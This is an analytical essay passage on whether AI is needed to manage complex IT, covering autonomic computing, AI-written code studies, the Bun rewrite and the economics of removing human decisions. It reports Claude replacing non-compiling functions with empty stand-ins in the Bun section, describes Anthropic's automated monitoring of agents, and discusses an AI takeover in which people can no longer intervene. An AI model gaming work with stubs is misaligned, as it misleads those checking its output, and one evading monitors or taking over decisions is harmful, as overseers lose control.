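In their design, a program called an autonomic manager looks after a component such as a database or a printer. It repeats four steps, using a shared store of knowledge about the system. Suppose the shop from the pricing example wants its checkout page to load within one second.

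1. Monitor: the manager measures the page and finds that it takes four seconds.
2. Analyse: it compares this with the goal and traces the delay to an overloaded payment program.
3. Plan: it decides to run two more copies of that program.
4. Execute: it starts the copies, then measures again.

Kephart and Chess used an upgrade to an accounting system to illustrate how a machine could make urgent decisions and leave the work that requires understanding the code to a person. The system installs five new modules, and within minutes its tests find wrong results from three of them. It immediately goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then studies the logs and the dependencies between modules, works out which of the three is at fault and sends a report to a programmer, who repairs the module.

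Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control in stages. At first, software would only collect information for administrators, and later it would suggest what to do. As people came to trust it, they would let it make and carry out minor decisions, and would make fewer but more important ones themselves. People would still set the goals. Kephart and Chess warned that self-managing systems would reduce human error in daily operation but magnify any mistake in the goals. An attacker who changed the goals would also gain far more power than in an ordinary system.

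This is an engineer's version of the great transition hypothesis, except that IBM did not think machine intelligence was essential. Horn wrote that the obstacle had little to do with building thinking machines. He expected self-repairing systems to start with rules from human experts and discover their own only later. Kephart and Chess believed that engineers could achieve autonomic computing without fully solving AI. Horn also admitted that making computers simpler for their users would, paradoxically, require more complex systems. Somebody also has to understand and maintain the autonomic managers.

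The Internet passed a billion users in about 2005 and now has several billion, with an IT workforce well short of 200 million. Horn was predicting what would happen without new approaches, and new approaches arrived, so this doesn't refute him. IBM gradually stopped promoting the name "autonomic computing", but its feedback loop became common in cloud computing, in which companies rent computers from a few large providers. For example, Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014, uses such a loop to run programs on many computers. If an engineer specifies that three copies of a program should be running and Kubernetes detects only two, it starts another.

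The outcome supports half of IBM's argument. The industry did need systems that largely manage themselves, because nobody could start and stop programs by hand on the scale of a modern cloud provider. But the basic loop in Kubernetes is ordinary automation, because its programmers specified what to do when a copy of a program is missing. The forecast that administrators would be overwhelmed led mainly to better rules, and to the work being concentrated in a few companies with very skilled staff.

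Automated managers have also interacted in unplanned ways. In October 2025, two automated processes that maintained the network addresses of an Amazon database service interfered with each other and left an address record empty. Many websites and apps stopped working. The automation could not repair the record, so Amazon's engineers took over and corrected it by hand.

### Ways to manage without machine intelligence

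If people cannot manage complex information technology alone, there are several alternatives to letting machine intelligence decide. Horn's own manifesto includes an example of one. He compared computing with the telephone network, where the automatic switches AT&T introduced in the 1920s let the number of calls grow without a matching growth in the number of switchboard operators. These switches had no intelligence. Callers took over part of the operators' work by dialling the number themselves, and each digit moved the equipment according to fixed rules.

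Fixed rules can also act much faster than people. A fuse cuts the current before anyone notices a fault, and a website can refuse new visitors when it has too many. One such rule can handle many kinds of disturbance, including some its designer never imagined, because it responds to the overload whatever the cause. But the response is crude. An online shop can turn visitors away for ten minutes, but a hospital can't block access to patients' records for that long. Rules therefore fail where every simple response would do too much harm and nobody can list the right responses in advance.

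Designers can also reduce the number of disturbances by making systems simpler. A company with 500 differently configured computers may face 500 versions of the same fault. If the computers are identical and hold no data of their own, an engineer can replace any faulty one with a fresh copy without finding out what went wrong. But a flaw in the shared design will affect all 500. Simplicity may also mean giving up functions that customers want, so a firm may choose not to make its systems manageable even when it knows how.

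Better tools can reduce people's workload and still leave the decisions to them. Suppose a data centre's staff receive 600 alerts a day and spend five minutes on each. That is 50 hours of work, enough for just over six people on eight-hour shifts. If the number of alerts rises tenfold, the centre needs about 63 people. A tool that groups alerts with the same cause might bring the number back to 600, and the original six or seven people would still decide what to do. But as Simon pointed out in 1971, a new information system saves attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces, so a tool that sends its own warnings about every alert would not save any.

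Tools and extra staff help people handle more work but do much less to reduce delay. If a fault spreads through a network in ten seconds, a person who needs five minutes to assess it will be too late, however many colleagues she has. This is Wiener's point about the driver who sees the wall too late, and it is the strongest reason for letting machines decide. High-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, is an example. But people can often slow the process down or set a rule in advance that halts it, so delay makes machine intelligence necessary only when the process can't reasonably be slowed and no fixed rule is good enough.

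A market can coordinate activities that no single person or machine understands as a whole. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central planning in 1945. He imagined that somewhere in the world a new use for tin appears, or a source of tin is lost. Most users never learn which happened. They see only that tin costs more, so they use less of it, and the makers of substitutes produce more. Each person knows only their own circumstances, but their areas of knowledge overlap enough for the price to carry the necessary information from one person to the next.

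In Ashby's terms, millions of buyers and sellers each respond to their own disturbances, and together they have far more responses than a central office could. Hayek's argument therefore weakens the assumption that a complex economy needs a single mind, human or artificial, to run it. It also explains why people might keep control of an economy none of them understands, since they already control one in this limited sense.

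Markets work less well for the technical side of the problem. A shop can learn from a price that computing power has become scarce, but not which line of code is making its payments fail. A firm that buys cheap, insecure software may also pass most of the damage on to its customers or to other firms on the same network, so the price is too low and too many firms buy it. Hayek's argument also doesn't require the buyers and sellers to be people. Kephart and Chess wanted programs to negotiate with one another and bid in auctions, and they described the global economy as the largest autonomic system. But they warned that programs that all learn at once keep changing one another's environment, and they cited work that found instability among competing pricing programs like those the imaginary shop uses.

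The alternatives limit the second link of the hypothesis but don't refute it. Machine intelligence is necessary where people would be too slow or too few, the cases are too varied for fixed rules, and nobody can acceptably simplify, delay or divide the task. Some work in information technology probably meets all three conditions, such as defence against an attacker who keeps changing methods within seconds. Horn's and Beniger's examples don't establish that most information-technology work does.

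### Can machines manage complex systems either?

The philosopher Barry Smith and the mathematician Jobst Landgrebe raise the opposite objection in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). If they are right, complexity may exceed human capacity without machines being able to help. Systems would then be unreliable and break down often, with nobody in charge of them.

*Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024) summarises Landgrebe and Smith's argument that artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the general abilities of a human mind, is mathematically impossible. They argue that engineers need a mathematical model of a system to build an AI that imitates it. Complete models of complex systems are impossible, they say, and the human brain is a complex system, like most systems in nature. They point out that nobody can model even a primitive single-celled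 organism, because more than 100,000 biomolecules interact inside it. Their example from language is the pause in conversation, whose right length depends on the occasion, the mood, the other person's social standing and even whether that person has just looked at a phone. They accept that engineers can model some parts and aspects of complex systems, and that AI can imitate those.

The best reply is that managing a system doesn't require a complete model of it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without any model of the weather, because it measures the temperature and corrects the error. Under Ashby's law, a regulator needs enough responses and a way to pick the right one, which can be much less than a full description of the system. Human administrators also work from partial models, so machines with partial models should be compared with them.

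Information technology is also easier to model than the brain. Fjelland notes that mathematical models have had their greatest success in the design of machines, and every computer instruction has an exact definition. Exact instructions don't make a large program predictable in practice, but they let engineers copy it, test it and rerun it from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a brain. However, customers and criminals change their behaviour in response to the shop's website, so the website and its users together are closer to what Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

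They can also answer that a partial model works only in conditions like those its makers built or trained it for. A program that has learned to manage a network from five quiet years has few examples of the rare failures in which its decisions matter most. This is a serious objection to relying on such a program, though experienced engineers have also seen few disasters. People may do better in a new situation because they can use knowledge from outside the network, such as the news that a flood has reached the power station.

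AI results from 2026 support the reply to Landgrebe and Smith on one point. The bugs that Claude Mythos Preview reportedly helped find suggest that a machine without a complete mathematical model of complex software can still detect important faults in it, including some that the software's developers missed. A machine with an incomplete model can therefore do better than people at a task that requires close study of complex code.

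However, finding bugs is a test that favours AI. An AI can often confirm a suspected flaw by triggering it, and it can be useful even if it misses most flaws. A program that runs a payment network has to respond acceptably to nearly every disturbance, and some of its mistakes may go unnoticed for months. The results therefore don't establish that AI can run complex systems reliably over long periods. They also don't refute the claim that general intelligence is impossible for machines, because a machine could become excellent at finding bugs without having general intelligence.

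The great transition doesn't require general intelligence. Fjelland accepts Landgrebe and Smith's argument against general intelligence in machines but rejects the conclusion in their book's title, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. He thinks computers may still come to rule the world in a looser sense, because technology changes the people who use it, for instance by letting their skills fade. He adds that many leading figures in Silicon Valley regard technological progress as inevitable. If he is right, people could hand important decisions to machines that manage complex systems only moderately well, and later find that they can no longer do the work themselves.

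## Software development as the closest test

Software development is the most direct test of the great transition hypothesis because AI both helps people manage complex programs and writes new code that somebody may later have to understand. If AI adds complexity faster than it helps people cope with it, using AI could create a need for more AI.

This suspected loop has four steps:

1. AI writes more code than programmers used to write by hand.
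2. People can review only a shrinking share of it.
3. Organisations bring in AI to review and repair the code as well.
4. Fewer people know the resulting software well, so going back to human work becomes harder and AI writes even more of the code.

The loop would break at the second step if the extra code needed little review, and at the third if ordinary tests caught the mistakes. It would break at the fourth if people could still resume doing the work themselves with manageable effort.

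### How much of the code AI writes

The largest figures come from companies that sell AI. Google put the share of its new code written by AI at about 25 per cent in October 2024 and later at more than 30 per cent, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put the figure at 75 per cent on 22 April 2026, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and that engineers still had to approve the code. By October, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai was calling the number "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Ghosh's *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that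 its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its own products in May 2026.

Independent estimates are lower, though they are older and cover different work. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python and ran it on more than 30 million recorded code changes. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States and that this had raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6 per cent. In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals that EconoTimes cites, respondents thought AI had written or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

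The first step of the loop requires the total amount of new code to grow, and a high AI share doesn't establish that it has. If AI writes 75 of every 100 new lines and programmers would otherwise have written the same 100 themselves, there is no extra code to review.

### More code, but few extra releases

The total grows, but much less of the growth reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Apparent non-users from the same year would have made a poor comparison because many may have used AI privately.

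The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another programmer normally reviews before anyone merges it into the shared code. A release is a version packaged for users.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level before AI |
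|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this decline to human bottlenecks. AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to review it, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and it would be zero for left and right shoes because a spare left shoe can't replace a missing right one.

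A simplified version with a single stage shows what 0.25 implies. Let *a* be the amount of AI-written code and *h* the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. If both count equally, then

output = (½*a*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Doubling *a* raises output by 21 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of AI-written code would raise it by only 26 per cent, because *h* has not changed.

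Part of the decline may also arise because AI tends to write wordier code, so a 17-fold rise in lines exaggerates the extra work done, and because one release may now contain more than it used to. But app store data also suggest that the gains shrink before they reach users. The number of new apps has risen in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

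More of the extra code went into use at a company that pushed strongly for AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, and the monthly number per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3.

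That is a 2.09-fold increase, but AI may not have caused all of it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and removed company-wide trends using coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Stricter methods gave smaller and statistically uncertain effects, the lowest about 14 per cent. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

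The gain was about 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022 but 12 per cent in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the hypothesis poorly, because if people needed AI mainly to cope with accumulated complexity, one might expect it to help most with old code. However, the newer collections also used more modern technology, which may be easier for AI to work with.

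### Who reviews the code

The same company offers the best evidence for the second and third steps of the loop. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold from early 2025 to April 2026, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

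Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39 to 21 per cent. Both before and after the change, humans approved about half of all pull requests without any comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but the records don't show which ones did.

People reviewed more pull requests than before, even though the percentage they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. People commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310. The number with no human review grew about ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

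Time pressure is a plausible reason for the move to automated review. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable unlabelled ones. Among changes that people commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge and about 73 hours in 2026, after a peak of 114. The company restored its overall speed by letting more changes bypass this queue, including through automatic approval. It chose this under pressure from its own target and could also have hired more reviewers or accepted fewer changes, so the data from this one company don't show that automated review was necessary.

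The effect on software quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were somewhat more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but their likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by almost as much. They were busier in general, with no sign of extra repair work. These measures would not detect faults nobody had noticed yet, or code that was becoming harder to change. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

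Google's figures are also encouraging. In the four weeks after it introduced its model Argon to its engineers, code submissions rose by 30 per cent and reversals of earlier changes fell by a third, according to Pichai. Mint points out that these figures don't establish how much of the improvement AI caused or whether it will last. A badly designed module may cause no trouble until someone has to change it a year later.

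Anthropic has taken automated checking further by applying it to the behaviour of its AI agents as well as to code. It says Claude now leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. One automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts each week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. People's knowledge of what the agents do therefore depends heavily on how well the automated systems select those 50.

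### Whether AI makes code more complex

The amount of code to review can grow without the code becoming more complex, since a thousand simple, separate additions may be easy to manage. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested for added complexity more directly. It compared 806 open-source projects on GitHub that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 that had a similar history of activity but had not adopted it. Cursor leaves a settings file in a project, and the file's date showed roughly when each project began to use it, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025.

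In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. That gain disappeared after two months, but there were lasting increases of 41 per cent in code complexity and 30 per cent in warnings from programs that search code for likely mistakes. A further analysis linked the accumulated warnings and complexity to slower work later. Complexity rose even after the researchers allowed for the speed of development, so the extra code was not the only cause.

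This is the clearest evidence that AI can produce the complexity it is supposed to manage. It also fits Lehman's law of increasing complexity. But half of the Cursor projects had three or fewer contributors, and their tools were much weaker than those of 2026. In the company with the doubling target, the speed gain grew over time instead of disappearing. Better tools or stronger review might explain the difference, but the company study did not measure code complexity, so the lasting gain does not prove that the code stayed manageable.

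### One engineer and a million lines

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) gives a detailed account of how one person can supervise AI on this scale. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. He used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of the company's models before its public release.

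Bun had suffered from crashes and memory leaks. In Zig, programmers must state when to release each piece of memory, and they sometimes forget or release it twice. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes. But Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought translating them by hand would take three engineers about a year.

Rewriting a large program often takes longer than planned, and a nine-month plan can take more than two years. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that the old program usually keeps gaining features during the rewrite, so the new version never quite catches up. Claude rewrote Bun in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices, which left little time for the old program to change.

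Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tested them on three of the 1,448 files. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewing copies saw only the new code, not the first copy's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. Another copy then fixed the mistakes. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

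Sumner checked the translation process because the result was too long to check line by line. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year, to read carefully at 500 lines an hour. He read the translation rules, watched the output for problems and compared many passages of the old and new code side by side. When he noticed that Claude was replacing functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, he changed the instructions for the whole process instead of fixing each case himself.

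Sumner's strongest check was Bun's existing test suite, which did not depend on Claude's judgement. The suite had about 60,000 automated tests, which made more than a million individual checks, and they were written in a language that the translation did not affect. The new version had to pass all of them on six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the code.

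The tests and the AI reviewers still missed at least 19 new faults, all of which the team later repaired. In one case, Claude had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Any programmer who compared the two values would have seen the difference, but no single person could compare everything.

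The new version is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the version number of a then unreleased Bun in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This supports Sumner's claim that the tool already ran on the translated program, but it is little evidence of how many faults remain. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and uses less memory, but he is judging his own project and his employer's model.

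Bun was an especially favourable case for human supervision because the old program showed what the new one should do, and the tests could detect many departures from it. A new payment system has no old version to compare it with, and its tests may be based on the same misunderstandings as its code. If AI writes both, a person who sees every test pass may learn only that the code matches the AI's understanding of what the system should do.

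The translation also reduced how much judgement Bun will need in future. Rust's compiler applies fixed rules, so it can catch many memory errors without machine intelligence. Sumner says that anyone who understands the old code can understand the new code, because the translation follows it closely. People used AI once to move a recurring task to ordinary automation, which is the opposite of the suspected loop.

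### Finding flaws and repairing them

Security is a second source of pressure on human programmers. The monthly number of CVE records has roughly quadrupled in a year, and human repair teams can't keep up unless they have grown or become faster.

Suppose a team can repair 100 flaws a month and receives 80 reports, so it has no lasting backlog. If reports quadruple to 320 a month, the backlog grows by 220 a month and reaches 2,640 after a year. To keep up, the team would have to work more than three times as fast or decide that most of the reports can wait.

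CVE counts record when someone published a flaw, not when someone repaired it, so they can't show whether this is happening across the industry. Many published flaws already have a repair. NIST's decision to stop adding details to every record is evidence that its staff have too much paperwork, not that the number of unrepaired programs is growing.

Repair can keep pace in a well-funded project such as Bun. Since the translation, an automated system has continuously tested the parts of Bun that read files and code. It sends any bug it finds to Claude, which proposes a repair for a person to review. After 100 billion test runs, this had produced only about 15 pull requests, few enough for people to read carefully. The team also addressed the findings from 11 rounds of AI security review. A volunteer who maintains a widely used package alone may have neither the time nor the money for this.

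By writing repairs, AI can therefore relieve the pressure that AI-driven searches create, but someone must still confirm that each flaw is real and that its repair breaks nothing else, and users must install the new version. If those steps depend on people, the steps become the new bottleneck. It is well established that people and machines now find flaws faster, but the claim that flaws are found faster than they are repaired across the industry is still an inference.

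### Going back to work without AI

The fourth step has the weakest support. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment that was hard to run because programmers didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had earlier run a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could do with AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). That result now applies mainly to the tools of early 2025.

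A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for the original group and 4 per cent less for the newcomers, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

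This is evidence of reluctance, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A programmer who refuses to spend 20 hours on a two-hour task may still be able to do it. Dependence requires more than reluctance, such as a loss of skill or knowledge of the code, or deadlines that people can no longer meet on their own.

The figures from the company with the doubling target allow a rough estimate of the extra work needed to go back. To give 89 per cent of its current pull requests a human review again, people would have to review about 31 per cent more pull requests than they do now. To comment on 39 per cent again, they would have to comment on about 86 per cent more than they do now. That would be expensive, but a profitable company could probably afford it. If AI also stopped writing code, people would have fewer changes to review. The company would work more slowly, and its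 programmers would have to learn code that none of them had written or read closely. He and colleagues did not measure how much work that learning would take.

AI can also make it easier to undo earlier decisions. Before the translation, Bun's choice of Zig was practically permanent, because a rewrite would have stopped other work for a year. A company might similarly use AI to simplify a neglected program or explain it to new staff, and then need less help with it. This works only if the company uses some of the time it saves to make its code easier to understand, instead of spending it all on new features.

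Even the well-supported parts of the loop began differently from what the great transition hypothesis predicts. The company turned to AI because its management wanted more output, not because its programs had become too complex for its engineers. The extra output then overloaded the reviewers. The Cursor projects provide the missing connection between AI and complexity, but the study did not test whether their developers responded by relying on AI more. They could instead have slowed down and tidied up their code.

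## How competition removes human decisions

The software company with the doubling target let more code through without human review because its reviewers had become the slowest step. Its managers had set the target themselves and could have dropped it. A firm whose rivals have already removed their slowest step has less freedom, because it may lose customers if it keeps a careful reviewer. A machine-run economy could therefore come about even if no manager, customer or government wanted one.

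Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that firms and individuals let AI make more of their decisions because it cuts their costs and wins them market share. Some would rather keep a say in these decisions, but competitors that don't insist on one can force them to give it up. The gradual disempowerment thesis extends similar reasoning to states and cultures.

This pressure does not depend on complexity. A firm may replace someone whose decision is easy simply because she takes an hour over it.

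### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a lender needs ten hours to process a loan application. Collecting and checking documents takes nine hours, and a loan officer's decision takes one. New software then does the document work 100 times faster, which cuts the total to 1.09 hours. The officer's decision now accounts for 92 per cent of that time. If software made the decision 100 times faster as well, the whole process would take 0.1 hours, or six minutes.

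The table shows what the lender gains by replacing the officer's hour with a machine decision that takes 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds. The gain depends on how much faster the rest of the work has become.

| Speed of the other work | Total with the officer | Her share of the time | Total without her | Gain in speed from replacing her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 hours | 10% | 9.01 hours | 1.1-fold |
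| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 53% | 0.91 hours | 2.1-fold |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 92% | 0.10 hours | 10.9-fold |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.009 hours | 99% | 0.019 hours | 53-fold |

The loan officer works at the same speed in every row, and replacing her always saves 0.99 hours. But a rival without a loan officer would be only slightly faster in the first row and 53 times faster in the last.

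How much an hour's delay matters depends on how soon customers need credit. A family buying a house in three weeks has little reason to change lender to save an hour. But a shopper who wants credit at the till won't wait that long, so the slower lender loses nearly all such customers.

The lender can also save time without removing the officer. If it hires nine more officers, it can decide ten applications at once, but each applicant still waits an hour for a decision. If better summaries let an officer decide in six minutes, the total time per application falls from 1.09 to 0.19 hours. Her six minutes are still more than half of that total, so the pressure to replace her returns as the rest of the process gets faster.

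### Weak links

Growth economists use the same kind of bottleneck to predict how much AI will speed up the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks that are all essential. For n equally important tasks, their core equation is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task that people or machines perform. Sigma (σ) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, even an unlimited amount of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, and output can't exceed the amount of the scarcest task. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links and set σ at 0.3.

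The loan example is a special case of this equation. If σ is ½, both exponents become −1, and for two tasks the equation reduces to

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂

Y₁ is the number of applications whose documents the lender can check in an hour, and Y₂ is the number the officer can decide on in an hour. Each application therefore takes 1/Y₁ hours to check and 1/Y₂ hours to decide, for a total of 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ hours. Even if document checks took no time, the lender could process only one application an hour, ten times its original speed.

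Jones and Tonetti first estimate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US national output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, infinite productivity in software would raise total output by less than 1 per cent. For cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, the gain would be less than a fifth. These results are sensitive to σ. If it is 0.75, automating cognitive work would more than triple output.

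Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace of US private business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In the simulation, income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always perform some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

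Others expect faster growth. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that followed a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), full automation would be hard to reconcile with slow growth because automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks.

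In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of this disagreement to economists' belief that weak links seriously limit growth. But both camps can accept that slow human tasks limit growth, and they disagree mainly about how long people will keep doing those tasks.

### A brake on growth and a reason to remove people

When human work is the bottleneck that slows growth, replacing it with machines becomes profitable. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) shows this using a task with two essential sub-tasks. As long as machines can do only one, adding machines makes the human sub-task scarcer and more valuable, so wages and the workers' share of income rise. Once machines can do both, they become substitutes for people, and the workers' share falls towards zero.

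Growiec gives the example of the American bookseller Borders, which automated its stock records and invoices and put its catalogue online, but lost to Amazon. He says Amazon went further and delivered books without any human input. This is an exaggeration, since Amazon relied on warehouse workers and delivery drivers, but the example shows that a firm can win by automating more of the process than its rival, without automating all of it.

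The same incentive exists in Jones and Tonetti's model. A firm gives a task to machines when a dollar spent on machines gets more of it done than a dollar spent on wages. As other tasks become faster, the remaining workers can earn more, which makes it worthwhile to replace them.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, US private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023, even if machines had improved just as much. The estimate is rough, because they used ChatGPT's research tool to judge which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

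Growiec and Prettner apply the argument to decisions. Transformative AI, as they discuss it, could do every economically valuable task better than people. These tasks include high-level decisions in business, politics and the armed forces, which people make far more slowly than such AI would. If people kept making these decisions, the economy could grow faster than it does today, but its growth could not become explosive. In their view, a technological "singularity", in which the economy no longer needs human input and grows at least ten times faster, therefore requires an AI takeover. In such a takeover, AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer intervene.

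This argument explains what explosive growth would require but doesn't establish that a takeover will happen. Growiec and Prettner think people could not hold out for long, because somebody would eventually exploit the unused opportunity. Yet they use probabilities from 1 to 100 per cent for a takeover after transformative AI arrives to illustrate different forecasts of human extinction from AI. They chose these figures to match well-known people's overall forecasts, so the range is not evidence for any particular probability. But it does show how much the conclusion depends on whether competition leaves people no choice.

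The argument also assumes that the need for high-level decisions grows with output. A loan officer who decides every case slows lending when applications double, but a board that sets lending limits once a year does not. People could therefore keep some important decisions without slowing the economy much. They would still lose the case-by-case decisions, which would be enough to make the economy machine-run as defined here.

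Weak links protect human work better than they protect human decisions. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may keep for at least several decades:

- helping a patient with dementia through a confused night
- rewiring a renovated building
- running a kindergarten classroom
- negotiating a delicate business deal
- playing professional sports

Only the business deal is mainly a decision about production, prices, investment or hiring. If software made all other such decisions while people still cared for patients and rewired buildings, weak links would limit growth, but machines would still largely run the economy.

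*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example in which human decisions are the weak link in research. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. These decisions hold up research only until machines can make them well enough.

### The race for speed in trading

Financial trading shows how far competition can push people out of decisions when speed determines who wins. Cramton, Budish and Shim studied this race for speed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), using exchange data accurate to a thousandth of a second.

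Their main example involves two products that follow the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. One is the E-mini, a futures contract that trades electronically in Chicago, and the other is SPY, a fund that trades on exchanges near New York. When the E-mini rises, some traders still offer SPY at its old price for a moment. The first trader to respond can buy SPY, sell the E-mini and make an almost riskless profit. Cramton and colleagues found that the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while a person needs about 200 milliseconds just to react to a signal.

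The profit from a typical opportunity stayed about the same, so greater speed mainly changed who earned it. Around 2010, a company spent an estimated $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area, which cut a message's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds. A trading firm on the old route would lose to one on the new cable, even though neither had learned anything new about the companies in the index.

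The race also raises costs for other investors. A market maker is a trader who continually offers to buy and sell. When news arrives, the market maker tries to cancel its old offers while many faster traders try to accept them. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so an acceptance often arrives before the cancellation and the market maker loses money. It recovers these losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, which everyone who trades with it pays.

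People lost this work because they were too slow, not because the decision was too complex. Buying the cheaper of two nearly identical products is a simple choice. The case is strong evidence that competition can remove human decisions, but weak evidence for the great transition hypothesis.

Cramton and colleagues blame the design of the market and propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, 100 milliseconds and then find the single price at which supply matches demand. Orders that arrived during the same interval would compete on price instead of arrival time. A trader who was one millisecond faster than another would benefit only when news came in the last millisecond before an auction, which is 1 per cent of the time.

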